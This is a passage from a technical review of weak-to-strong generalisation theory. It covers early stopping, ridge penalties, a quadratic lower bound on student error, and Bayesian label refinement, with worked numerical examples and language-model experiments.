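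For their neural network, Oh and colleagues assume that inputs with both easy and hard signals are much more common than inputs with only hard ones. Some inputs with both are necessary, because without them the teacher's labels would be random on every input that has a hard signal, and the student would have nothing to learn the hard signals from. But the requirement that they be much more common seems to be there only to make the proof easier, because the student still gained in simulations where each kind made up 30% of the inputs.

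## Early stopping and regularisation

Oh and colleagues' student network was most accurate early in training and then lost much of its advantage over its teacher. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the same happens in a simpler network, where a formula gives the student's predictions at every moment of training.

### A student that learns some directions faster than others

Both models are *random feature networks*. Each unit in the first layer applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, to a random weighted sum of the inputs. Training leaves these random weights unchanged and adjusts only how much each unit contributes to the output. The two models draw their first-layer weights from the same distribution and differ only in their number of units, so the student has no pre-training or special knowledge of the task.

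The teacher is narrow, but it trains on unlimited true labels and finds the best fit its units allow, so all of its error comes from having too few units. The infinitely wide student starts with zero output weights and learns the teacher's predictions on unlimited inputs by *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Such a student picks up different parts of the teacher's function at different speeds. Write the teacher's function as a sum of uncorrelated directions, with Tᵢ the amount in direction i. After training for time t, the student's amount is

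Sᵢ(t) = (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) Tᵢ

where ψᵢ measures how strongly the student's features vary along direction i. If the first layer is linear and the inputs are uncorrelated, the directions are simply the inputs and ψᵢ is the variance of input i. As t grows, every factor approaches 1 and the student becomes the teacher. In this model, a student that trains to the end has zero gain.

An invented example with two directions, learned at speeds 1 and 0.01, shows the effect of early stopping. The teacher's squared error is 0.25 in both cases, and the table gives the student's.

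| Training time t | Truth (1, 0), teacher (1, 0.5) | Truth (0, 1), teacher (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.247 | just above 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With truth (1, 0), the teacher's mistake lies in the slow direction. By t = 5 the student has learned over 99% of the correct part and only 5% of the mistake. It beats the teacher at every finite time after about 0.7, though the gain eventually shrinks toward zero. With truth (0, 1), the mistake lies in the fast direction, so the student learns it long before the truth, and no stopping time gives a gain.

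Every factor in the formula lies between 0 and 1, so with early stopping the student's component in each direction is the teacher's component shrunk toward zero. This helps where the teacher's component is too large in magnitude or has the wrong sign, and hurts where it is too small. Where the teacher has no component, the student learns none. The student can therefore improve on the teacher only if, in at least one direction, the teacher's component is too large or has the wrong sign.

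A student can improve on its teacher just because the teacher's predictions are too large overall. If both directions had speed 1, the student would always be a scaled-down copy of the teacher, and scaling (1, 0.5) down to 80% reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.2. But a teacher that has found the best fit its features allow, like the one in Medvedev and colleagues' model, already has the right scale, so no scaled-down copy can beat it. To improve on such a teacher, the student has to learn the teacher's correct part faster than its mistakes.

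All of this assumes the student starts from zero. A student that starts elsewhere moves from its starting point toward the teacher, and stopping early preserves what it already had in the slow directions. Suppose the truth is (1, 1), the teacher has learned only (1, 0), and the student starts at (0, 1). With the same speeds as before, the student's error is about 0.002 at t = 5 and 0.99 at t = 500, while the teacher's error is 1. The pre-trained student of Moniri and Hassani is a nonlinear case of this. One gradient step on the teacher's labels aligns its first layer with the easy direction without losing the hard one, but they note that prolonged training could make it forget the hard direction.

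### Why a narrow teacher's mistakes are slow to learn

Early stopping gives a large gain only if most of the teacher's error lies in slow directions, and proving that it does is the hard part of Medvedev and colleagues' analysis. Their linear model shows why the error lies there. If the target is one input with variance 1 and there are 1,000 irrelevant inputs, then in their theorem each irrelevant input has variance 0.01 and the teacher has 100 units. Each unit mixes all 1,001 inputs at random, so the teacher can't output the useful input without including some of the others.

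Let L be the teacher's error, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Because the teacher has found its best fit, its remaining error is uncorrelated with its predictions, so those predictions contain exactly a fraction 1 − L of the true function. The missing fraction L contributes L² to the error, and the irrelevant inputs contribute the other L − L². A student that copied only the useful direction would have an error of L².

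In this example, the formulas of Oliveira and Paquette give a teacher error of about 0.083. Of this, 0.007 is the missing part and 0.076 comes from irrelevant inputs. By t = 5 the student's error is about 0.008, about a tenth of the teacher's.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, with a suitable stopping time, the student's error is at most of order kL², ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of useful inputs. In their simulations of the linear model, the best student's error was close to 1.12 × L^2.03. No student in this model can do better than order L².

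For ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the student's error provably falls at least as fast as L^1.49, where L is the teacher's error. This exponent depends on *Gaussian universality*, the unproved but well-tested assumption that the random features give the same average errors as Gaussian ones. Simulations suggest the true exponent is higher. With 32 inputs, a student of 16,384 units and teachers of 16 to 256 units, the fitted exponent was 1.85.

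Their general theorem covers any teacher that has found its best fit, whether or not its features are random. Let ψ_target be the speed of the slowest direction that the truth uses. Beyond some cut-off, count the remaining directions as slow, with ψ_slow the speed of the fastest of them, and let κ be a guaranteed share of the teacher's error that lies in these slow directions. If the truth has average square 1,

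student's error ≤ [1 − κ(1 − (ψ_slow t)²)] × L + e^(−ψ_target t) / (2 − e^(−ψ_target t))

The last term is the part of the target that the student hasn't learned yet, and the bracketed expression grows as the student learns the teacher's mistakes. Keeping both small requires training long enough for the student to learn the target's directions, but stopping before it learns much along the others. The theorem is therefore useful when the student learns the target's directions much faster than the others.

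However, a gain doesn't require a large gap. With speeds of 1 and 0.5, truth (1, 0) and teacher (0.8, 0.4), the teacher's error is 0.2 and κ is 0.8. This teacher is the best fit possible with a single feature that mixes the two directions two to one. The theorem's bound is at least 0.25 at every stopping time, but the student's actual error at t = 3 is about 0.15.

### How long the student can train

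Oliveira and Paquette split the student's error at each point in training into bias and variance. The *bias* is the error of the average student over all the teachers that different random units could have produced. The *variance* is how much the student changes from one teacher to another. Bias falls as the student learns the target, and variance rises as it picks up the peculiarities of its own teacher. In the example with 1,001 inputs, the bias falls from 1 to 0.007 while the variance rises from 0 to 0.076. The best time to stop is when the bias is near its minimum and the variance has barely begun to grow.

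They then work out how the result depends on the stopping time for ReLU networks on a sphere. The directions are *spherical harmonics*, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere. Harmonics of higher degree vary more finely. With d inputs, the student needs a training time of order d^(k+1) to learn degree k, so it learns smooth functions first. A ReLU network has components of degree 0, degree 1 and every even degree.

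If the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁷ units, the teacher's error is of order d⁻⁵. The student's error depends on the highest degree it has learned when training stops.

| Highest degree learned | Student's error | Compared with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order 1 | far worse |
| 2 | order d⁻¹⁰ | the square of it |
| 4 | order d⁻¹⁰ | the square of it |
| 6 | order d⁻⁷ | better, but not the square |
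| 8 | order d⁻⁵ | the same order |

For a target of degree k and a teacher with d^α units, the student gets the full improvement if it stops anywhere from degree k to degree (α + k)/2, which is 4.5 here. If it stops after that but by degree α, it gets a smaller improvement. Beyond degree α, it has learned the degrees that contain most of the teacher's mistakes. If α is at most k, the teacher can't learn the target, and the teacher's and student's errors both stay of order 1 no matter when the student stops.

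The stopping time therefore doesn't need to be precise. The student in the table can train d² times longer than it needs to learn the target and still get the full improvement. These results only track powers of d, so a student whose error is of the same order as its teacher's may still be better by a constant factor.

Oliveira and Paquette prove these results for formulas that approximate the two errors when d is large, and they assume that real random networks follow the formulas. Their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs agreed closely with the formulas. Medvedev and colleagues' bound on the student's error needs no such assumption, but it is looser. For a target of degree 2, it guarantees an improvement only if the teacher has more than about d⁴ units, whereas the formulas predict an improvement from d² units.

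### Targets with several parts

A target may combine components that the student learns at very different times. Oliveira and Paquette show that for any such mixture, the student can still improve on the teacher by a power of d if the teacher has enough units to learn every component, although the improvement may no longer be quadratic. The student has to stop training after it has learned the target's highest degree but before it reaches the degrees that contain the teacher's errors.

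Early stopping can fail to give a quadratic improvement when the target combines components of different degrees. Suppose the target is mostly of degree 2, plus a small component of degree 4 with an average square of order d⁻⁵. A teacher with d⁵ units has an error of order d⁻³, so a quadratic improvement would reduce the student's error to order d⁻⁶. If the student stops before learning degree 4, it misses the small component, which adds an error of order d⁻⁵. If it trains long enough to learn that component, it also learns the degree-4 errors the teacher makes in fitting the degree-2 component, which again add about d⁻⁵. No stopping time gives an error below order d⁻⁵, even though either component alone would allow a quadratic improvement.

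The outcome is worse if the teacher can't learn the small component. Suppose the teacher has only d³ units and the degree-4 component has an average square of order 1/d. The teacher misses nearly all of this component, so the student can't learn it from the teacher's labels. The teacher's error and the student's lowest error at any stopping time are then both of order 1/d. The student still improves on the teacher, because early stopping removes the teacher's mistakes on the degree-2 part. In the case Oliveira and Paquette plot, the student's error is about half the teacher's.

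The student can also stop before learning some component of the target and still improve by a power of d, as long as the average square of that component is negligible compared with the teacher's error.

The misfit doesn't show when to stop training, because in this model the student gets closer to the teacher in every direction throughout training. A developer who trained until the score on held-out weak labels stopped improving, as EleutherAI did with its language models, would end up with a student that had copied the teacher. Choosing a better stopping time requires some true labels or prior knowledge of how complex the target is.

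### Ridge penalties as a substitute

A student can train to convergence and still avoid copying its teacher if its loss penalises large weights. With unlimited weak labels and a ridge penalty of λ, the student learns a fraction ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + λ) of the teacher's component in direction i. As with early stopping, this fraction is close to 1 in directions with large ψᵢ and close to 0 in directions with small ψᵢ.

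In the two-direction example with truth (1, 0), a penalty of 0.065 reduces the error from the teacher's 0.25 to about 0.008. Early stopping reaches 0.0006, because its factors separate fast directions from slow ones more sharply. With truth (0, 1), the best penalty reduces the error by only about 0.000006.

Moniri and Hassani analyse ridge regression when all inputs have the same variance, so that a penalty can't favour one direction over another. The teacher learns from noisy true labels with a ridge penalty. The best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features divided by the number of true labels. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student never improves on the teacher, whatever penalty the student uses.

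If the teacher's penalty is too small, a student with its own penalty can reduce the error. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, and the teacher has four true labels per feature. With no penalty, the teacher's error is 1/3, excluding the noise in the labels themselves. With unlimited weak labels, a student with a penalty of 1/3 shrinks all the teacher's coefficients by a quarter, which reduces the error to 0.25. The best penalty for the teacher would have been 0.25, which would have given an error of about 0.24.

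Improvement is harder when weak labels are limited. If the student has more weak labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty still lets it improve on the teacher. If it has fewer, it loses part of the teacher's function even without a penalty. Moniri and Hassani's error formula then implies improvement only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below its best value and the student's penalty is neither too small nor too large.

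A student can beat an optimally penalised teacher if its own penalty is lighter along the right direction. Moniri and Hassani model this with a student that has learned one direction in pre-training and penalises it less than the others. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between that direction and the truth. In their simulations, a student with a low correlation never beat an optimally penalised teacher, but students with higher correlations did for some penalties. The lighter penalty has the same effect as a faster learning speed in the early-stopping model.

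### What a penalty does to the scaling law

Wu and colleagues study how quickly the errors of two random feature networks, the weak and strong models, fall as the number of true labels, n, grows. Both models have limited data and a ridge penalty. The analysis assumes that the variance along each direction and the target's coefficient on it both decline as powers of the direction's rank. Each model then learns roughly the first n^z directions, where z depends on its penalty, number of features and number of labels.

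The student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's only if the student's z is smaller, meaning that the student learns fewer directions than the teacher did. In this setting, the condition is necessary regardless of which model has more features.

For example, let the k-th direction have variance k⁻² and the target's coefficient on it be k^(−1.5). The best possible error for either model then falls as n^(−2/3), which requires z = 1/3. A teacher with enough features and too small a penalty may have z = 1, so it fits about as many directions as it has labels. It learns noise as fast as signal, and its error doesn't fall. A student with z = 1/3 and at least n weak labels reaches the best rate. With a thousand times as many true labels, the student's error is a hundred times smaller.

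But a teacher with the right penalty would have reached the same rate by itself. Wu and colleagues prove that the best exponent is the same for both models, so the student can improve on the exponent of a badly tuned teacher but not on that of a well-tuned one. As in Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, the scaling laws describe formulas that approximate the errors. Wu and colleagues prove that the approximation is accurate enough in some of these cases, and it also matched experiments on images of handwritten digits.

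The penalty matters for this result. According to Wu and colleagues, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) showed that in linear regression without a ridge penalty, training on a teacher's labels can reduce the error but can't improve the scaling law. This is consistent with the gains Zeinalpour and Najafi found without a penalty, because a student can have a smaller error than its teacher at every n while both errors fall at the same rate.

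### Early stopping is replaceable, but some filter is required

In Medvedev and colleagues' model, the student must stop training early to outperform its teacher, because nothing else keeps it from copying the teacher. Adding a ridge penalty to the student removes this requirement.

By the copying argument, a student that can represent its teacher and trains on unlimited data still needs some filter of this kind to outperform the teacher. A filter is not sufficient, though, as the example with truth (0, 1) and Moniri and Hassani's optimally penalised teacher both show. It has to remove more of the teacher's error than it adds by suppressing part of the true signal, and whether it does so depends on the target.

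Several other assumptions in the random-feature theorems are made for convenience. Medvedev and colleagues state that their results for infinitely wide students extend to finite ones that are wide enough. The teacher doesn't need to be optimally trained. Assuming it is lets us calculate exactly how much of the teacher's error comes from parts of the target it fails to learn and how much from mistakes it adds, but a poorly regularised teacher gives the student more mistakes to remove.

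## How much a teacher's error limits its student's

Early stopping and ridge penalties can remove a teacher's mistakes, but they can't restore part of the target function that the weak labels lack. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of learning rules, if squared error is scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error. For example, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01, but not 0.001.

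### The shortest argument

Suppose the truth y is scaled so that its average square is 1. A function's *size* is the square root of its average square, and L is the teacher's squared error.

1. Suppose the teacher T is the best fit that a weighted sum of its features allows. Its remaining error y − T is then uncorrelated with T, so Pythagoras' theorem gives 1 = (size of T)² + L. The teacher's size is √(1 − L).
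2. Suppose the student never amplifies its labels, so that its size is at most the teacher's.
3. A function of size s is at least 1 − s away from a function of size 1. The student's squared error is therefore at least (1 − √(1 − L))², which is at least L²/4.

If L is 0.9, for example, the teacher's size is 0.32 and the student's error is at least 0.47.

The argument doesn't depend on the student's features, so better features can't get around the limit. Suppose the student's only feature is the truth y. The projection of a best-fit teacher's labels onto y is (1 − L)y, so the student learns (1 − L)y and its error is L².

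Medvedev and colleagues prove that the limit of L²/4 also holds for a chain of students of any length, provided each student learns from the one before and none amplifies its labels. Under these conditions, the last student's predictions are still no larger overall than the teacher's.

### Which models the theorem covers

Their main theorem uses a stronger condition, *shrinking optimality*. A model has this property if scaling its predictions down never brings them closer to the function it learned from, measured over the whole distribution of inputs. If the teacher has it with respect to the truth, and the student with respect to the teacher, then

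d(S, y) ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²

The proof relies on the fact that a shrinking-optimal model must lie inside the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the function it learned from. The teacher therefore lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the truth, and the student lies in a smaller ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The bound is the smallest squared distance from the truth to any point where the student could lie.

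| Teacher's error L | Student that keeps only the true part (L²) | Theorem's lower bound | Shortest argument's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0092 | 0.0026 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The theorem allows errors slightly below L² because a student can sometimes do better by keeping some of the teacher's mistake than by discarding all of it. If the student's only feature mixes the truth with the mistake in the right proportion, the student also keeps more of the truth. With L = 2/3, this student's error is 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a student that keeps only the true part.

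Several kinds of training on unlimited labels satisfy the condition:

- least squares on any fixed features, including pre-trained ones
- the best fit within any convex class that contains the zero function
- training with any convex penalty that is smallest at the zero function, such as a ridge penalty
- gradient flow on the output weights, starting from zero and stopping at any time

The bound therefore applies to linear heads on frozen features, the main example in Charikar and colleagues' theory. It also applies to a student that penalises one well-chosen direction less than the others.

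The bound can fail if the student doesn't start from zero. The student in the previous section started at (0, 1), with truth (1, 1) and teacher (1, 0). On the scale used here, the teacher's error is 0.5 and the student's falls to about 0.001, far below the 0.19 in the table. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge this exception and compare such a student to a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce Chinese names from a teacher who speaks no Chinese. The bound can also fail with penalties that pull the student toward a pre-trained model, and with convex classes that leave out the zero function.

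The formula also needs its condition on the teacher. Moniri and Hassani study teachers with too small a penalty, whose predictions are too large. Suppose such a teacher's predictions equal the truth plus unrelated noise with an average square of 1/3. A student that removed the noise would have no error, but the formula would give an error of at least 0.089.

### The part of the target that the teacher cannot learn

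Oliveira and Paquette prove a matching result, with L² in place of ¾L², for the formulas that approximate the errors of random feature networks. Their proof also shows which targets allow the full quadratic improvement. Split the target into the directions that the student learns at different speeds. Let pᵢ be direction i's share of the target's average square, and let hᵢ be the fraction of that component that a typical teacher fails to learn. Then

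teacher's error = Σ pᵢhᵢ

student's error ≥ Σ pᵢhᵢ²

The second line holds because an early-stopped student only shrinks the teacher's components, so on average it misses at least as much of each one as the teacher does. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the student's error is at least L².

The two sides are equal only if the teacher misses the same fraction of every component that the target uses. This happens when the target consists of harmonics of a single degree, which is also when early stopping achieves the quadratic rate. Oliveira and Paquette extend this from ReLU to other activation functions, provided the network has a component of the target's degree. A tanh network, for example, has only odd degrees.

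For linear random networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove the quadratic rate without relying on approximate formulas. One version keeps the teacher's error L fixed as the networks and the number of inputs grow, and bounds the student's error by 100L², so it guarantees that the student beats the teacher only if L is below 0.01. For ReLU networks they prove only an exponent of 1.49, but in their simulations the exponent rose from 1.55 with 16 inputs to 1.90 with 64. They suspect that the student with 16 inputs was too narrow.

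If the target has a component that the teacher can't represent, hᵢ is 1 there, and squaring it still gives 1. For example, a teacher could miss 1% of everything it can represent and all of one component that it can't.

| Target's share in the missing component | Teacher's error | Student's error is at least | Largest possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 100-fold |
| 0.01% | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 50-fold |
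| 1% | 0.0199 | 0.0101 | 2-fold |
| 10% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.09-fold |

Oliveira and Paquette conclude that if the teacher is too small to learn some part of the target, early stopping can reduce the error by at most a constant factor. The 0.01% row suggests that this is too strong as a general statement. The limit applies when the missing part makes up a fixed share of the teacher's error, as in their degree-4 example, but not when it makes up a negligible share.

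### An accurate student from a near-chance teacher

Medvedev and colleagues summarise their bound as meaning that a student cannot "boost" a teacher that is only slightly better than chance. Wu and Sahai seem to prove the opposite in *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*, where the teacher's accuracy tends to 50% while the student's tends to 100%.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose the truth y is +1 or −1 on each input, and a best-fit teacher has a squared error of 0.9. Its predictions are then T = 0.1y + e, where e is uncorrelated with y and has an average square of 0.09. If e is independent normal noise, the teacher's sign is right on 63% of inputs. A student that removes e predicts S = 0.1y. Its squared error is 0.81, which is above the lower bound of 0.65, but its sign is right on every input, so its classification error is zero.

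The two theorems differ in other ways too, and any of these might have explained the conflict instead.

| | Quadratic lower bound | Near-chance teacher, accurate student |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any function with average square at most 1 | A category, +1 or −1 |
| Weak labels | The teacher's numerical predictions | The signs of the teacher's scores |
| Training | Any rule that leaves the model shrinking-optimal over all inputs | The smallest weights that fit a limited number of labels |
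| Error | Squared error | Share of inputs with the wrong sign |
| Effect of multiplying all predictions by 10 | Changes the error | None |

Whether the lower bound applies depends on the type of label. If a teacher's ±1 labels are right 60% of the time, their mean squared error is 1.6, because each wrong label has a squared error of 4. Shrinking the labels to a fifth of their size would cut the error to 0.96, so the labels aren't shrinking-optimal and the theorem doesn't cover them. However, Wu and Sahai remark that training on the teacher's numerical scores would change only constants in their results. The student would still become accurate, so its improvement doesn't depend on using ±1 labels.

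Their models also learn from limited samples, which the lower bound doesn't cover, but its conclusion still holds for them under squared error. In the notation of their spiked covariance model, the signal in the student's score is at most of order n^(u − q − r). The theorem requires u < q + r, so the signal shrinks to zero as n grows. In the successful phase the noise shrinks even faster, so the student's sign becomes almost always right while its scores approach zero. Its squared error against the ±1 truth therefore approaches 1, the error of always predicting zero. In the earlier numerical example, the student with 316 million weak labels was 94% accurate. By the same rough calculation, its score is only about a tenth of the signal plus a little noise, which puts its squared error above 0.8.

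The conflict is therefore about scale. Taking the sign turns 0.1 into 1, the kind of amplification that the lower bound rules out. Someone who knows that the truth is always ±1 can take the sign of the student's predictions and reduce the squared error to zero as well.

Amplification can also help with numerical targets, because a developer who knows L can undo the shrinkage by dividing the student's predictions by 1 − L. In the early-stopping example with 1,001 inputs, this would reduce the student's error from about 0.008 to about 0.0003, well below the theorem's limit of 0.006. Estimating L takes some true labels. The quadratic limit therefore applies to students that learn from weak labels by shrinking them, and a small amount of outside information about scale can remove that limit.

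### What makes a teacher good enough

Under squared error, a good teacher's labels contain most of the truth at roughly the right scale. In the settings that the lower bound covers, the student's error can't be small unless the teacher's is. A student can still improve on a poor teacher, but it may remain almost useless, as in the last row of the first table.

How much a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the kind of error the teacher makes. If a teacher with an error of 0.02 misses the same fraction of every component, its student's error can be about 0.0004. If half of the teacher's error comes from a component that the teacher can't represent, the student's error is at least 0.01.

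Under classification error, a teacher barely better than chance can produce a perfect student, as long as its labels lean toward the truth and the student can filter out its mistakes. A more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose a teacher predicts y exactly on 90% of inputs and −y on the rest, which form a recognisable group. If the student's features can represent that group, the student copies the teacher and is 90% accurate, whereas the student of the 63% accurate teacher above makes no mistakes. The ranking reverses under squared error, which is 0.4 for the 90% accurate student and 0.81 for the other.

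A third standard applies when people rely on a model's stated confidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on both the student's error and its *calibration*, meaning how well its probabilities match how often it is right, and concludes that the teacher must do well on both. The student S = 0.1y shows why accuracy isn't enough. It is right on every input, but converting its output to a probability in the simplest way gives the correct category only 55%. Its cross-entropy is 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.69 of a coin flip. A few true labels would reveal that the student is underconfident, and raising its confidence would lower the cross-entropy without changing its answers.

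## Latent concepts the student already holds

The limits in the previous section apply to students that shrink the teacher's labels. A pre-trained student could instead treat the labels as evidence about which task the teacher is demonstrating, and then answer from its own knowledge. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, model this idea and prove that a student can correct its teacher this way.

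### The mixture and the Bayesian update

Their model treats a language model as a mixture of *latent concepts*, which are ways of answering that it learned in pre-training. Concept k gives answer y to input x with probability p(y | x, k), and the student starts with weight αₖ on that concept. After it sees n weak labels y′₁, …, y′ₙ on inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it predicts

p(y | x, labels) = Σₖ wₖ p(y | x, k)

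wₖ ∝ αₖ × p(y′₁ | x₁, k) × … × p(y′ₙ | xₙ, k)

The second line is Bayes' rule, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced this account to explain how language models learn a task from examples in their prompt.

In an invented example, concept A labels a film review by the reviewer's opinion and concept B by the tone of the words. They agree on plain reviews and disagree on sarcastic ones. The true task is A, and the teacher labels 70% of sarcastic reviews correctly. The student assigns a 70% probability to a labeller giving the answer of whichever concept it follows. Each sarcastic review whose label matches the opinion then multiplies the student's odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each one whose label matches the tone divides them by the same factor.

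| Sarcastic reviews labelled | Labels matching A and B | Odds on A from an even start | Odds on A from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 30 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 14 and 6 | 880 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 30 | 21 and 9 | 26,000 to 1 | 260 to 1 |

If the student starts with equal weight on both concepts and ten labels split 7 to 3 in favor of A, it ends up with 97% of its weight on A. If it then applies A without mistakes, it labels 97% of sarcastic reviews correctly. Averaged over all possible splits of ten labels, its accuracy is 87%, compared with the teacher's 70%. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves a general version: the weight on wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and faster the more their predictions differ from the right concept's.

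The student escapes the copying argument because no concept in its mixture reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

### Why plain training keeps the teacher's bias

In an example from Somerstep and colleagues, the concept is a pirate's voice and the teacher's weakness is factual error. They told Falcon-7B, a small model, to answer questions in that voice, and it said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. Plain training on such answers teaches the student both the voice and the weakness. After GPT-3.5 trained on them, it answered a request for rhymes with "instruct" in a pirate's voice but gave no rhymes.

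In their mathematical version, each concept is a list of regression coefficients, which we can picture as a vector. The concept vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The teacher's vector T overlaps with the target concept by an amount c between 0 and 1, and doesn't overlap with any rival. Plain training fits the weak labels with a penalty that pulls the student toward its starting point S₀, the weighted average of its concepts. With unlimited labels, it learns uT + (1 − u)S₀, where the penalty determines u. If error is the squared distance from the target vector, expanding the square gives

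student's error = u² × (teacher's error) + (1 − u)² × (starting error) + 2u(1 − u)(1 − α)(1 − c)

where α is the student's starting weight on the target. (The bound that Somerstep and colleagues prove has half the last term.) No term is negative, and the first two can't both be zero if the teacher and the starting student are both wrong. More labels don't help.

This rules out a perfect student but still allows a gain. Suppose the target is (1, 0, 0), a rival concept is (0, 1, 0), the student starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the teacher is (0.6, 0, 0.6). The teacher's error is 0.52 and the student's starting error is 0.5. With u = 0.5 the student learns (0.55, 0.25, 0.3), whose error is 0.355, so plain training beats both the teacher and the starting student. By the formula, a small pull toward the starting point lowers the error whenever the teacher's error exceeds (1 − α)(1 − c).

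Somerstep and colleagues also judge success differently from Burns and colleagues, arguing that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the student performs better than it did before weak-to-strong training. A student can fail that test and still outperform its teacher.

Awano and Suzuki (2026) get a more favourable result for training on a teacher's outputs, using a different model. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they study a student whose pre-training has narrowed the target feature down to an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. They prove that gradient descent on a transformed version of the teacher's outputs finds the feature with about s^1.5 samples. For a task of difficulty p = 4 on their scale, with d = 10,000 and s = 100, the student needs about 1,000 samples, while their procedure for training the teacher needs about 10 billion (both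 figures ignore constants and logarithms). But the theorem guarantees only that the student finds the feature about as precisely as the teacher did, not that it corrects the teacher's errors.

### Asking the student to relabel

*Label refinement* uses the student's knowledge before the student is trained on weak labels. The developer puts some weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt, asks it to write new answers to the training questions, and then fine-tunes it on those answers. In the Billy the Kid example, GPT-3.5 answered in a pirate's voice and named Paul Newman.

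In the regression model, Somerstep and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most of order

dσ²/m + Σ (αₖ/α) e^(−ρn), with ρ = c²/(36σ²)

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts, m is the number of relabelled questions, n is the number of weak labels in the prompt, d is the number of coefficients and σ² is the noise in the answers. The sum is the weight that the student leaves on wrong concepts, and it shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. Halving the teacher's overlap c with the target means that the student needs four times as many examples.

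The proof assumes that the student carries out the Bayesian update exactly and treats the examples as independent. Somerstep and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption. They also prove a version for a more realistic model of text, but it holds only in the limit as the number of examples grows to infinity.

### The error that relabelling leaves

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether either method recovers the target exactly. They allow more general concepts and a target that may be a mixture of them. For plain training, they again give a lower bound on the error that depends on the biases of the teacher and the starting student. Here the two biases may point in opposite directions, and if they are also equal in size, an even mixture cancels them. The printed bound appears not to account for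 this case, so the error is irreducible only if the biases don't cancel.

For refinement, they show that the relabelled answers follow the student's own concepts in proportions

ŵₖ = Σⱼ qⱼ × P(student infers k when the concept is j)

where qⱼ is concept j's true share of the target. If the target is entirely concept A and the student infers B 10% of the time, then 10% of the new labels follow B, whether there are a hundred of them or a million.

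This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the error is irreducible for a prompt of fixed length, while a longer prompt makes such confusion rarer. If the target is a mixture, though, a longer prompt may hurt. Suppose 70% of the correct answers follow concept A and 30% follow concept B. A student that assumes all its examples come from one concept will become certain of A as the prompt grows and relabel everything to match it.

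Somerstep and colleagues also analyse a student that corrects one weak label at a time. The weight it leaves on a wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the square of the gap between the label expected under that concept and the teacher's typical label. The bias is therefore small on questions where this gap is large for every wrong concept. But the bias stays large if the teacher's labels are far from the label expected under the right concept.

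Suppose that for one question the student expects labels around 1 under the right concept and around −1 under a rival, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and initially gives the two concepts equal weight. The true answer is 1.

| Teacher's average label | Average weight on the rival | Average label after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 14% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.29 |
| −0.2 | 64% | −0.29 |

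Refinement makes an unbiased teacher's labels slightly worse, improves the labels in the middle rows, and moves those in the last row further from the truth. Pooling many labels would help in the third row, where they favour the right concept on average, but in the last row pooling would only make the student more certain of the rival concept.

Somerstep and colleagues show that a better method exists in principle by constructing one. It estimates every concept in the student's outputs and in the teacher's labels, matches each of the teacher's concepts to its nearest counterpart in the student, and combines the teacher's proportions with the student's version of each concept. They prove that this converges to the target, but describe the method as idealised and possibly impractical. Even in their regression case, the rate they cite gives an error that shrinks like the eighth root of 1/n,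 so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 million times as much data.

### What happened with language models

The 2024 experiments used four small teachers, each prompted to write like a pirate. GPT-4o scored the students from 1 to 10 on content and on style. The table shows the scores of GPT-4o-mini students on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, averaged over the four teachers.

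| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement with examples in the prompt | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Training through an intermediate model | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Training on both the teacher's and the student's own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Training through an intermediate model passed on the style but lost much of the content. Mixing in the student's own answers protected the content at the expense of style, as the regression formula predicts for a stronger pull toward the starting point. (Somerstep and colleagues used this as a stand-in for a method of Burns and colleagues that they couldn't run without access to the model's weights.)

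They also tested mathematical reasoning, which is harder to describe as a choice of style. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on answers from any of three small teachers didn't improve it and often made it worse, but training it on refined labels did improve it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined labels.

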